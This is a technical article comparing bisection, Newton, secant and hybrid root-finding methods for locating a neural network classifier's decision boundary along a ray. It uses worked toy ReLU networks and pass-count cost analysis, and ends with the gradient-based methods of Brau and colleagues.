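# Locating a neural network's decision boundary along a line: bisection, Newton's method and their cost in network passes

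## The classifier along a ray and the cost of one evaluation

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each class it can recognise, and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The length of the smallest change to the input that alters this label is a common measure of the network's robustness at that input. Finding this length is hard because it means searching in every direction at once. Finding where the label changes in one fixed direction is much easier, because only the distance is unknown. Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval, and Newton's method, which follows the slope of a function towards zero, both solve problems of this kind. Both methods spend nearly all their computing time running the network, so it is natural to compare them by the number of runs they need.

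### Logits, rays and crossings

A network with C classes gives an input x the raw scores z₁(x), …, z_C(x), called *logits*. Most classifiers convert these into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the label is the same whether it is chosen by logit or by probability. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) treat such inputs as unclassified in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*.

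Now fix an input x with label c and a direction ν, a vector of length 1. The points x + tν, for t ≥ 0, form a *ray*, and t is the distance from x. Let f(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x) be the lead of class c over a rival class j. The *margin function* is this lead along the ray:

g(t) = f(x + tν)

The function g is positive at t = 0. A *crossing* is a distance t at which g changes sign, and the *first crossing* is the smallest positive one. Networks consist of continuous operations, so g cannot change sign without passing through zero. An interval whose ends have opposite signs (a *bracket*) therefore contains a crossing. An interval whose ends have the same sign may contain none or two, since g can change sign and change back.

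With more than two classes, Brau and colleagues try two ways of choosing the rival class. The first takes each rival in turn, which keeps f as smooth as the network but requires C − 1 searches. The second subtracts the highest rival logit, so a single search covers every rival, but g has a kink wherever the highest rival changes. The two options agree on the same ray, because the first crossing against the highest rival is the earliest of the first crossings against the individual rivals.

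Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 also multiplies the starting value g(0), the *logit margin*, by 10 but leaves every crossing in place, so g(0) is not a distance. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the logit margin still ranks inputs correctly by their distance from the boundary. On robustly trained image classifiers, the correlation between margin and distance was as high as 0.86, though it was clearly weaker for two of the models. For some networks, then, g(0) is a usable guide to which inputs are fragile, but finding the distance still requires a search.

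### Why a crossing is only an upper bound

The *boundary distance* of x is the length of the shortest change, in any direction, that gives x a different label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) expresses it as the minimum, over all directions, of the distance at which the label first changes, and *Sign-OPT* (2019) keeps that formulation. One ray gives one candidate for the minimum. If g has a crossing at t, then inputs at distance t, or just to one side of it, have a different label, so the boundary distance is at most t. The label may change at a shorter distance in another direction, and measurements on this ray cannot rule that out.

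For example, if an input has two coordinates and the original class leads by 6 − 3a − 4b after a change (a, b), the boundary is a straight line at distance 6/5 = 1.2 from the input. Along the first axis, g(t) = 6 − 3t, which reaches zero at t = 2. Along the second axis, the crossing is at t = 1.5. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), g(t) = 6 − 5t. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary, so its crossing at t = 1.2 equals the boundary distance. In the direction (0.8, −0.6), g stays at 6, so an evaluator who tried only that ray would have no reason to think the input fragile.

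A ray at an angle θ to the perpendicular meets a flat boundary at the boundary distance divided by cos θ. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically around 1/388 in size. Half of all random rays would point away from a flat boundary, and most of the others would meet it at hundreds of times the boundary distance. The direction therefore has to be chosen well, usually by using the *input gradient*, the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the input's coordinates.

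Practitioners accept upper bounds because the exact minimum is out of reach for large networks in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) covers networks whose only non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It cites an earlier proof that verifying the robustness of such networks is NP-complete. It adds that when the length of a change is the sum of its absolute coordinate changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can even get within a factor of about ln n of the minimum for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP.

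A lower bound has to hold in every direction, so computing one requires information about a whole neighbourhood of x. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, get one by dividing the logit margin by a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the margin can change per unit of distance. In the two-coordinate example, that constant is 5 and the lower bound, 6/5, happens to be exact. For a deep network, the constant is hard to find.

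Valid pixel values in an image lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling, and a ray can leave that range before it reaches a crossing. Brau and colleagues drop the restriction, which can only reduce the boundary distance or leave it unchanged. The distance to a crossing outside the range is therefore still an upper bound on the unrestricted distance, but it does not bound the distance to the nearest misclassified image, because the crossing is not a valid image.

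### Building the margin from logits

Either logits or probabilities could in principle be used to define g, because both change order at the same points. With two classes, the crossing is where the original class's probability p equals 0.5. With more classes, a class can lead with a probability of 0.3, so p has to be compared with the highest rival's probability instead. Bisection uses only the sign of g, so it works the same with either definition. The choice matters a great deal for Newton's method because it uses the slope.

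Suppose the logit difference along a ray is g(t) = 10 − t. Newton's method moves from t to t − g(t)/g'(t). At t = 0 the value is 10 and the slope is −1, so the first step lands on the crossing at t = 10. The same method can be applied to h(t) = p(t) − 0.5, where p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(t − 10)). At t = 0 the value of h is 0.49995, but its slope, −p(1 − p), is only about −0.0000454 because the probability is almost flat there. The first step therefore goes to t ≈ 11,013, where the rival class leads by about 11,000 logits. The computed slope there is zero, so the next step divides by zero. For this g, a step from a lead of m logits has length sinh(m), which grows exponentially in m, and Newton's method on the probability converges only if it starts within about 2.2 logits of the crossing.

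The flatness comes from the factor p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), on networks that write captions for images, gives this as a reason to build attacks on logits. Its logit-based loss has a constant slope of −1 in the target word's logit until that logit becomes the largest. The flatness was a particular problem with defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the network's probabilities towards 0 or 1, but it also appears without any defence. In the attacks that *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) plots, the network's confidence in the wrong class reaches 100% after a couple of iterations, while the logits keep growing.

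In exact arithmetic a tiny slope would remain, but computer arithmetic may lose it. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that the leading class's probability rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. (Their margin compares the leading logit with all rivals combined; with two classes it is the logit difference.) Beyond that point standard code returns zero for the derivative with respect to the leading logit but still returns the derivatives for the other logits, so the evaluator gets an incomplete gradient without warning. The lead of 10 in the example is past the limit in bf16. Barron and colleagues rewrite the softmax to keep the small term. This fixes the rounding, but the probability is still nearly flat, so Newton's method on the corrected probability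 would still jump to 11,013.

Errors of this kind make a network look more robust than it is. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Rounding and underflow corrupt this gradient, so the attack misses label changes that exist. Losses based on a logit difference avoid the exponentials. Yu and colleagues criticize these losses for ignoring the remaining logits, which may be fair for an attack that is still looking for a good direction. The criticism doesn't apply on a fixed ray, because only the logits of the original class and its highest rival determine where the label changes.

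Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random, are an exception to the rule. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that their output is a probability by definition and that a gradient through the logits is distorted.

### What a pass costs

A *forward pass* is one evaluation of the network on one input, and F is the amount of computation it takes. In most networks, nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a single linear layer is enough to show how much computation derivatives add.

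Let the layer process N inputs at once, as the rows of an N × P matrix A, and multiply them by a P × M matrix of weights B. Each of the NM entries of the product AB is a sum of P terms, about 2P operations, so the layer costs 2NPM operations. A *backward pass* starts from the network's output and works back through the layers. It reaches this layer with an N × M matrix G, which holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of AB. From G it can form two products:

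- GBᵀ, the derivative for the layer's input, which the preceding layer needs in order to continue;
- AᵀG, the derivative for the layer's weights, which only training needs.

Each involves the same three dimensions and takes another 2NPM operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives this count, and *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) gives the same equality for convolution layers, the standard layers of image networks.

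A search along a ray keeps the weights fixed. Computing the value of g takes F, and computing the input gradient takes about F more, for a total of about 2F. If the software also computes the weight derivatives, the total rises to about 3F, and a third of that computation is unused.

The rule that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass applies to training. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the ratio at 2:1 for typical deep networks, within a range from 1:1 to 3:1. In the first layer it is 1:1, because training doesn't need derivatives with respect to the raw input. One of their test networks feeds 150,528 inputs into 4,096 units and has over 99.9% of its weights in that first layer, so with large batches its overall ratio approaches 1:1. The only derivative a boundary search needs is the one with respect to the raw input.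 On that network, a training step takes about 2F, and so does computing a value with its input gradient, but software that computes derivatives for both the weights and the input would take 3F.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering over 100 attack implementations, counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one unit, which fits the 2F figure. It counts passes because iterations are not comparable across attacks. Some attacks make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others restart or tune their own settings inside the loop.

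Newton's method on a fixed ray does not need the whole gradient. By the chain rule its slope is a single number:

g'(t) = ∇f(x + tν) · ν

In the two-coordinate example, ∇f is (−3, −4), and the slope along the first axis is −3. *Forward-mode differentiation* computes this slope without forming ∇f. It computes each intermediate value together with the rate at which that value changes as t grows. At the input, the value is x + tν and the rate is ν. A linear layer multiplies both by its weights, so it computes two products where a plain pass computes one. A ReLU keeps the rate if the value is positive and sets it to zero if the value is negative. A single run produces the logits and their slopes along the ray, and takes about 2F.

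So forward mode saves memory but no arithmetic compared with a forward and a backward pass. A backward pass needs the *activations*, the intermediate values of the forward pass, from every layer, so its memory use grows with the network's depth. Forward mode stores nothing for later, according to the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing. It also gives the slopes of all the logits at once, whereas a backward pass gives the gradient of one logit difference. With 1,000 classes, computing the slopes of all 999 single-rival margins on a ray takes about 2F in forward mode, against one forward and 999 backward passes. However, choosing the ray requires the full gradient, which has one number per coordinate. For the image above, a single backward pass computes this gradient, while forward mode needs 150,528 runs.

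Measured times don't match these counts exactly. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, timed both modes against a plain forward pass. A small convolutional network took 1.43 times as long in forward mode and 2.21 times as long with a backward pass, while a network of three fully connected layers took 2.47 and 4.17 times as long. These timings include differentiating with respect to the weights and updating them, so a ray search should take less time. JAX's documentation estimates that forward mode takes about three times as much computation as the function alone, but its example is the sine, whose derivative has to be computed separately, whereas the derivative of a linear layer is its weight matrix, which is already available.

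Baydin and colleagues also found almost no difference in memory between the two modes. This may be partly because each layer in their depth experiments had about a million weights and only about 65,000 activations per batch. On a large transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the difference would be obvious. By the formula in How To Scale Your Model, keeping every intermediate value of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 takes about 21 megabytes per token (a word or piece of a word). Software can save memory by keeping only some of these values and recomputing the rest, but recomputing all of them adds roughly another F to the backward pass.

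Attention layers, in which a transformer relates the positions of its input to one another, also push the cost above 2F. They multiply pairs of matrices that both depend on the input, so for each product the backward pass needs the derivative with respect to both matrices, and forward mode needs two extra products. For common layer proportions, the attention products take T/(8D) times as many multiplications as the rest of the network, where T is the number of tokens and D is the width. At a width of 8,192, computing the value and its derivative costs 2.02F with 1,024 tokens and 2.5F with 65,536.

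F measures arithmetic, not running time. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists memory bandwidth and memory size alongside arithmetic speed as limits on running time, and in measurements by Epoch AI most networks used between 30% and 75% of a graphics processor's arithmetic capacity. Evaluating a single input uses the hardware especially poorly, because it must fetch each weight of a fully connected layer for only one multiplication and one addition. Inputs in a batch share each fetch, so evaluating sixteen points of a ray in one batch requires 16F of arithmetic but may take little longer than evaluating one. Sixteen steps of bisection also require 16F, but they must run in sequence because each step needs the result of the previous one.

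## Bisection, Newton and secant steps on two small networks

Bisection takes many steps, but each takes little compute, and an evaluator can calculate the number of steps in advance. Newton's method and the secant method usually take fewer steps, but Newton's method can also run forever. Two networks small enough to work through by hand show what goes wrong and how to fix it. Their weights were chosen to cause problems, so these examples don't show how often such problems occur in trained networks.

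### Bisection

Bisection starts from a bracket, evaluates g at the midpoint and keeps the half where g has opposite signs at the two ends. Each step takes one forward pass (F) and halves the width, so shrinking a bracket of width w to a tolerance τ takes ⌈log₂(w/τ)⌉ passes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a width of 7 and a tolerance of 0.01, the ratio is 700, which lies between 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so bisection needs ten passes. Evaluating g at both ends of the starting bracket adds two more, for a total of 12F.

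When the search stops, the network gives the original label at the near end of the bracket and a different label at the far end. The distance to report is the one to the far end, because the evaluator has seen the label change only there. Numerical analysts often report the midpoint instead, which is at most half a bracket from a crossing and so gives the same accuracy with one fewer pass. However, the network may still give the original label at the midpoint.

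No method can guarantee the same accuracy as bisection in fewer evaluations, even if it also uses derivatives. Oliveira states this theorem in a doctoral thesis on search methods. Whatever point a method tries, there is a steadily falling function whose crossing lies in the longer of the two remaining parts, and the slope at that point doesn't rule this function out. So Newton's method can't improve on bisection's worst-case guarantee, and it can use fewer evaluations only on functions whose values and slopes happen to be informative about where the crossing is.

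The guarantee also covers only *a* crossing. Write (z)₊ for max(z, 0), the ReLU. A network with one hidden layer of four ReLUs can have this margin function on a ray, which will be called network A:

g(t) = 1 − 0.25t − 1.75(t − 0.5)₊ + 4(t − 1.25)₊ − 2.25(t − 2)₊

It starts at 1 and falls with slope −0.25 until t = 0.5, then with slope −2 until t = 1.25. It then rises with slope 2 until t = 2 and falls with slope −0.25 after that. It crosses zero at t = 0.9375, 1.5625 and 5.5, so the rival class leads in a narrow band close to the input and again after t = 5.5.

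At t = 7 the margin is −0.375, so [0, 7] is a bracket. The first midpoint is 3.5, where g = 0.5, so bisection discards [0, 3.5], which contains both of the nearer crossings. The next midpoints are 5.25 (g = 0.0625), 6.125 (g ≈ −0.156) and 5.6875 (g ≈ −0.047), and the search converges to the crossing at 5.5. This is a valid upper bound, but it is almost six times the first crossing. A finer tolerance would only locate 5.5 more precisely. Repeatedly halving the far end while the network still predicts a rival class there would not help either, because the network predicts the original class at 3.5. From the bracket [0, 1], bisection would have found 0.9375.

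Bisection cannot converge on the crossing at 1.5625 from either bracket, unless a midpoint happens to land exactly on it. The original class always leads at the near end of the bracket and trails at the far end, so the bracket shrinks onto a crossing where g goes from positive to negative, but at 1.5625 g goes from negative to positive. If three crossings lie at random positions in a bracket, the first and third are equally likely to be found, since reversing the interval swaps them. Corliss studied the general case in 1977, in *Which Root Does the Bisection Algorithm Find?*. According to the summary in Wikipedia's *Talk:Bisection method*, the odd-numbered crossings are all equally likely to be found, and the even-numbered ones have probability zero.

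### Newton's method

A Newton step moves from t to t − g(t)/g'(t), the point where the tangent to g at t reaches zero. It needs no bracket but takes about 2F of computation.

Its speed comes from a short calculation. Suppose that g is smooth and that r is a *simple* crossing, meaning that the slope there is not zero. Taylor's theorem gives, for some s between t and r,

0 = g(r) = g(t) + g'(t)(r − t) + ½g''(s)(r − t)²

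Dividing by g'(t) and rearranging gives the error after one step:

t_new − r = [g''(s) / 2g'(t)] · (t − r)²

The factor in brackets is nearly constant close to r, so each error is roughly a constant times the square of the previous one. If the constant is 1, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. If the initial error is large, squaring it doesn't reduce it, and the method may move away from the crossing.

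On a ReLU network, g is made of straight pieces. The second derivative is zero inside each piece, so a Newton step has zero error if t lies on the same piece as the crossing. On network A, any start between 0.5 and 1.25 leads to 0.9375 in one step. But a search from the input starts at t = 0, where g = 1 and the slope is −0.25, so the first step goes to 4. At t = 4, g = 0.375 and the slope is still −0.25, so the second step goes to 5.5. Bisection finds the same crossing but takes 12F, while Newton's method takes 5F, including a final evaluation to confirm that g is zero.

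Newton's method jumped over the first crossing because g becomes steeper after t = 0.5, which the slope at 0 doesn't reflect. The method can't jump over the first crossing if g is convex up to that point, because g then never becomes steeper on the way there. The tangent lies below the graph and reaches zero no later than g does, so the steps approach the crossing from the left.

Network A at least gives Newton's method a crossing to stop at. Network B has three ReLUs and a single crossing, at t = 3:

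g(t) = 5 − t − 2(t − 2)₊ + 2(t − 4)₊

This function decreases everywhere. Its slope is −1 up to t = 2, −3 between t = 2 and t = 4, and −1 after that. Newton's method starts at t = 0, where g = 5, and steps to t = 5. There g = −4, so the next step goes back to t = 1, where g = 4, and the one after that returns to t = 5. The search alternates between these two points forever, and each step takes 2F.

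The cause is that the middle of the function is much steeper than the rest. Let g have slope −s within a distance h of the crossing r, and a gentler slope −m outside. At a distance d > h to the left of r, the value is

g(r − d) = sh + m(d − h)

and dividing by m gives the length of the Newton step, d − h + sh/m. Starting from r − d, the step lands at

r + h(s/m − 1)

The landing point does not depend on the starting distance d, so every start on the left outer piece leads to the same point, and by symmetry every start on the right outer piece leads to its mirror image. If s/m is less than 2, that point is closer to r than h, so it lies on the steep piece and the next step lands exactly on r. If s/m is more than 2, the point lies on the opposite outer piece and the search never ends. In network B, r = 3, s = 3, m = 1 and h = 1, so the landing points are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1.

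In this setting, a cycle requires a slope ratio s/m of at least two. If the steep piece extends h₁ to the left of the crossing and h₂ to the right, then by the same calculation s/m − 1 must exceed both h₂/h₁ and h₁/h₂, so an off-centre crossing needs a larger ratio. A probability plotted along a ray has a smooth version of the same shape, which is why Newton's method on it converges only from close to the crossing.

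On functions made of straight pieces, Newton's method typically fails by cycling. All points on one piece share a tangent, so the next point depends only on which piece the current one is on. *Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form* (2017) therefore treats the method as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, which either reaches a solution after finitely many steps or begins to cycle. On a ray, the method can also land on a flat piece, where the next step is undefined, or step to a negative distance. *On the convergence of iterative schemes for solving a piecewise linear system* (2022) proves that cycles are impossible in one or two dimensions for the equations it studies. This result doesn't apply to network B, which has two kinks, because in one dimension those equations have only one.

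Even with smooth activations, g has kinks if it uses the highest rival logit. *An Open Newton Method for Piecewise Smooth Functions* (2018) handles these by replacing the tangent with a piecewise-linear model that keeps the kink. Near a crossing where the slopes on both sides have the same sign, the error still roughly squares at each step. This doesn't help with a ReLU network, because the piecewise-linear model is g itself, so a single step would mean solving the original problem.

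### The secant method and the order per forward pass

The secant method replaces the tangent with the straight line through the two latest points:

t_new = t₂ − g(t₂) · (t₂ − t₁) / (g(t₂) − g(t₁))

The secant method needs no derivative and reuses one old value, so each step takes only one forward pass, F. On network B, starting from 0 and 7 with values 5 and −6, its next two points are about 3.18 and 2.8. Both are on the steep piece, so the next step lands exactly on the boundary at 3. The whole search takes 5F, including the final check.

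Driscoll and Braun, in *Interpolation-based methods*, derive how fast the secant method converges on smooth functions. Near a simple crossing, each new error is about a constant times the product of the previous two. If each error is also proportional to the previous one raised to a power α, then α must satisfy α² = α + 1, which gives α = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. This power is called the *order* of the method, and Newton's method has order 2.

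Per step, then, Newton's method is faster, but it pays twice as much for a step. Two secant steps cost the same 2F and together have order 1.618² ≈ 2.618. To put any method on a common scale, take an order p reached at a cost of c forward passes and spread it evenly over the passes, which gives p^(1/c) for each:

- for Newton's method at 2F, 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.414;
- for the secant method at F, 1.618;
- for Newton's method with software that also computes the unused weight derivatives, at 3F, 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

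The two methods would be equally efficient if computing a value and its slope together took the equivalent of 1.44 forward passes. This is plausible for running time, since forward mode took just under 1.44 times as long as a forward pass on Baydin and colleagues' small convolutional network, though well over that on their fully connected one.

All of this describes what happens in the limit, and a search with a tolerance of 0.01 may be over before the limit has much to do with it. Embree (2009), in *Root Finding via the Secant Method*, runs both methods on 1/x − 10, which is zero at 0.1. Newton's method starts at 0.15, and the secant method at 0.01 and 0.15. Charging 2F for a Newton step and F for each secant evaluation, the errors are:

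| Cost so far | Error of Newton's method | Error of the secant method |
|---|---|---|
| 2F | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 4F | 0.0063 | 0.010 |
| 6F | 0.00039 | 0.00023 |
| 8F | 0.0000015 | 0.000000012 |

The secant method ends up far ahead, but at 4F it is still behind, partly because its extra starting point was poor. An evaluator who needs only two correct digits would have no reason to prefer it on this function. Oliveira points out that, in general, the limiting behaviour may appear only very late in a run, and that finding a starting point close enough to rely on this behaviour is usually as hard as the original problem.

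The order of convergence matters even less on a ReLU network, because both methods can compute the crossing exactly from points on the linear piece that contains it. Newton's method needs one point and the slope there, while the secant method needs two points, and each takes 2F. The methods differ in how they reach that piece, and the order has no bearing on this. A trained network may have very many short pieces along a ray, so that g resembles a smooth curve at larger scales and only the last step is exact.

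The secant method is not guaranteed to converge either. On network A, g is 0.875 at both 0.5 and 2, so the line through these two points is horizontal and the secant formula divides by zero.

### Adding a bracket

Keeping a bracket alongside Newton's method makes it safe on network B. The bracket starts as [0, 7], and every evaluated point replaces the end with the same sign. If a Newton step would land outside the bracket or on one of its ends, the search takes the midpoint instead.

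The first Newton step goes from 0 to 5, where g is negative, so the bracket becomes [0, 5]. The next goes to 1, where g is positive, so the bracket becomes [1, 5]. From 1, Newton's method gives 5 again, which is already an end of the bracket, so the search uses the midpoint, 3, where g = 0. The midpoint is exactly at the crossing only because of the symmetry, but from any other point between 2 and 4, one more Newton step would have reached the crossing. The search takes 8F in total, for computing g and its slope at 0, 5 and 1, and g alone at 7 and 3.

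The same rule ends every cycle on a piecewise-linear network. Newton's method gives the same next point from every point on a piece, and once the search has evaluated that next point, it is either an end of the bracket or outside it. So each piece can produce at most one accepted Newton step, and every other step is a bisection. This guarantee is weak if there are thousands of pieces. A stronger rule also takes the midpoint after any Newton step that fails to halve the bracket. The bracket then halves at least once in every two evaluations, so if bisection needs t steps, this search needs at most 2t. Each of these steps takes 2F, so the search can use up to four times as much computation as bisection.

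Hybrids of bisection with the secant method have the same trade-off. An early one, by Dekker, uses the secant point if it lies between the best estimate so far and the midpoint, and the midpoint otherwise. But secant points can approach a crossing from one side only. The estimate is then good, but the bracket barely shrinks, and according to *Algorithm 748 Enclosing Zeros of Continuous Functions* (1995) it may stay wide until the last step. This is a defect when the goal is an upper bound on the boundary distance, because the far end of the bracket is the only point with a changed label. Evaluating one more point, a tolerance beyond the estimate, can fix this. If the label changes there, the search is finished.

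Brent (1971), in *An algorithm with guaranteed convergence for finding a zero of a function*, adds two things to Dekker's method. When three different values of g are available, the new method fits t as a quadratic function of g and evaluates it at g = 0. This always gives exactly one estimate, whereas a quadratic fitted to g as a function of t may never reach zero. The method also bisects instead of interpolating when the interpolated steps aren't shrinking by roughly half every two steps.

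Brent describes his method as never much slower than bisection, but the proven bound allows up to (t + 1)² − 2 evaluations where bisection needs t, as Bus and Dekker (1974) report in *Two efficient algorithms with guaranteed convergence for finding a zero*. With t = 10, that is 119 evaluations. Bus and Dekker's own hybrid methods need at most 4t or 5t, because they bisect or take a deliberately long step after a few steps without enough progress.

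The *ITP method* (interpolate, truncate, project), which Oliveira and Takahashi published in 2020, has no such penalty. To interpolate, it draws a straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the bracket and finds where the line reaches zero. To truncate, it moves this point a little towards the midpoint, by a distance that shrinks faster than the bracket. This often puts the point just past the crossing, so that the bracket shrinks from both sides. To project, if the point is too far from the midpoint to stay within bisection's number of steps, it moves the point to the nearest position that does.

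The room for this comes from rounding up the number of passes. With a bracket of 7 and a tolerance of 0.01, bisection needs ten passes, but ten passes are enough for a bracket of 10.24. The first point can therefore be up to 1.62 from the midpoint without breaking the guarantee, and every step that more than halves the bracket adds room for later ones. If the width divided by the tolerance is a power of two, there is no room and ITP is the same as bisection. This can easily happen by accident, for example with a bracket of 1 and a tolerance of 1/1,024. Allowing one extra pass avoids it.

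On network B, with the thesis's settings rescaled to a bracket of 7, ITP evaluates the points 3.5, 2.342, 2.962, 3.008 and 2.99994. The last two enclose the crossing in a bracket 0.0083 wide, after five interior evaluations instead of ten. The table below compares the methods on both networks, counting the evaluations at the ends. Newton's method and the secant method stop when g is zero, which is a tie, so confirming a changed label would take one more F.

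| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection on [0, 7] | 5.5, for 12F | 3, for 12F |
| Newton from 0 | 5.5, for 5F | endless cycle |
| Newton with the bracket [0, 7] | 5.5, for 6F | 3, for 8F |
| Secant from 0 and 7 | 5.5, for 4F | 3, for 5F |
| ITP on [0, 7] | 5.5, for 7F | 3, for 7F |

The bracket stops the cycle on network B but does not prevent the missed crossing on network A. Such a safeguard ensures that a search finds some crossing, but ensuring that it finds the first one requires information about g between the evaluated points.

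Larger tests of the hybrids show a similar pattern. Oliveira ran several methods on 24 functions, with a bracket of width 2 and an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰, for which bisection needs 34 evaluations. On the twelve smooth functions, MATLAB's *fzero*, a descendant of Brent's method, averaged 7.9 evaluations and ITP averaged 12.6, though both had a median of 8. On the other twelve, which had jumps, several crossings or a crossing of zero slope, *fzero* averaged 46.3 and ITP 27.8, with worst cases of 95 and 34. A ReLU network's margin has kinks but no jumps, so it doesn't quite match either group. The possible savings are also smaller for robustness measurements, because bisection reaches the accuracy they need in about ten steps.

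Novak, Ritter and Woźniakowski (1995), in *Average-case optimality of a hybrid secant-bisection method*, proved that for random smooth functions a hybrid needs on average about log log(1/ε) evaluations, up to a constant factor, for an error of ε. This is close to the best possible, and bisection needs on the order of log(1/ε). But their functions have at least two continuous derivatives, so the result doesn't carry over to ReLU networks.

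A bracketed search can also use derivatives directly. Mills (2016), in *Efficient statistical classification of satellite measurements*, locates class borders on the line between two points of opposite classes, using a classifier that is not a neural network. At each step, the method fits a cubic to the values and slopes at both ends of the bracket, finds where the cubic is zero, and uses that point to narrow the bracket. Mills searches for the zero of a difference of probabilities. Where that difference is flat, plain Newton steps could land far outside the bracket.

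### The limit set by number precision

Past a certain point, rounding errors keep further steps of any method from improving the estimate. If the computed margin is off by e, the computed crossing moves by about e divided by the steepness of g there. An error of 0.001 shifts network A's first crossing, where the slope is −2, by 0.0005, and the crossing at 5.5, where the slope is −0.25, by 0.004. For the same reason, a small margin doesn't guarantee a small error in t. *The rootfinding problem* interprets the value of g at an estimate as the amount by which g would have to change for the estimate to be exact. At t = 5.25 on network A, that value is only 0.0625, but the crossing is 0.25 away.

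Suppose the two logits are near 10 and the network outputs them in the 16-bit format bf16. Neighbouring bf16 numbers of that size are 1/16 apart, so rounding both logits can change their difference by up to 1/16. Where the difference has a slope of −0.25, this moves the crossing by up to 0.25, and bisection from a bracket of width 7 reaches that width after five steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the crossing moves by up to about 0.000004. Rounding inside the network adds to both figures.

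The input has limited precision too. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a direction that changes every coordinate equally moves each by 1/388 of t. A 32-bit pixel value between 0.5 and 1 changes in steps of about 0.00000006, so t has to change by about 0.00002 to move such a pixel one step. With smaller changes in t, some pixels move and others do not. Starting from a bracket of 7, there is therefore little use in more than about 18 halvings, whatever tolerance the code sets.

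Bisection is least sensitive to rounding, because rounding can change the sign of g only close to a crossing. The secant method is more sensitive because it divides by the difference between the margins at its two points. As the points approach each other, rounding error makes up more of that difference, and in bf16 the two margins may well be identical. Newton's method avoids this subtraction because it calculates the slope by differentiating the network.

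## Bisection and Newton along the input gradient: the methods of Brau and colleagues

The rays for networks A and B were given, but on a real classifier the evaluator has to choose one, and this choice can matter far more than the choice of root-finder. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (2023), the journal version of their 2022 paper, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues used the input gradient to set the ray and ran both bisection and Newton's method along it. Brau's later doctoral thesis, *Methods for Certifiable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, presents the same experiments with a reworked theory.

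### Why the ray follows the gradient

Let f be the original class's score minus a rival class's score, and let p be the point nearest to x on the boundary f = 0. The line from x to p meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving p a little along the boundary would shorten the line. The gradient of f at p is also perpendicular to the boundary, because f stays at zero along it. So the shortest path from x to the boundary runs directly opposite to ∇f(p).

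The evaluator doesn't know p, but can compute the gradient at x. If x is close to the boundary and the gradient changes slowly, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. Brau and colleagues therefore use

ν = −∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In the earlier two-coordinate example, this gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction whose crossing equalled the boundary distance. The direction is exact there because the gradient is the same everywhere. On a piecewise-linear network it is exact whenever x and p lie in the same affine region. Further from the boundary the gradient at x can point well away from p, and an error theorem in the same paper bounds the damage.

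With this ray, Newton's method also needs no further passes for its first step. The slope at the start is g'(0) = ∇f(x) · ν = −‖∇f(x)‖, so the first step goes to t = g(0)/‖∇f(x)‖, and the evaluator already computed g(0) and ‖∇f(x)‖ when choosing the direction. Later steps need the slope at new points, but they stay on the original ray even if the gradient there points in a different direction.

### One search per rival, or one search in total

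With more than two classes there are several gradients to choose from. *Closest Boundary* uses all of them. For each rival class j, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at x of the lead f_j = z_c − z_j, where c is the original class.
2. Turn it into a unit direction ν_j, as above.
3. Search for a crossing t_j of g_j(t) = f_j(x + tν_j).
4. Keep t_j and ν_j if t_j is the smallest distance so far.

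The minimum is used because the label can change only where some rival's score equals that of the original class. The boundary distance is therefore the smallest of the distances to the C − 1 single-rival boundaries, and t_j is an estimate of one of these. t_j is also an upper bound on the boundary distance, even if another rival's score exceeds the original class's earlier on the same ray.

*Fast Outer Boundary* makes a single search. It subtracts the highest rival logit from the predicted class's logit, as described in the first section, and follows the gradient of that difference. At x the highest rival is the runner-up, so Fast Outer Boundary uses the same ray as Closest Boundary's search against the runner-up, but it checks every rival along that ray.

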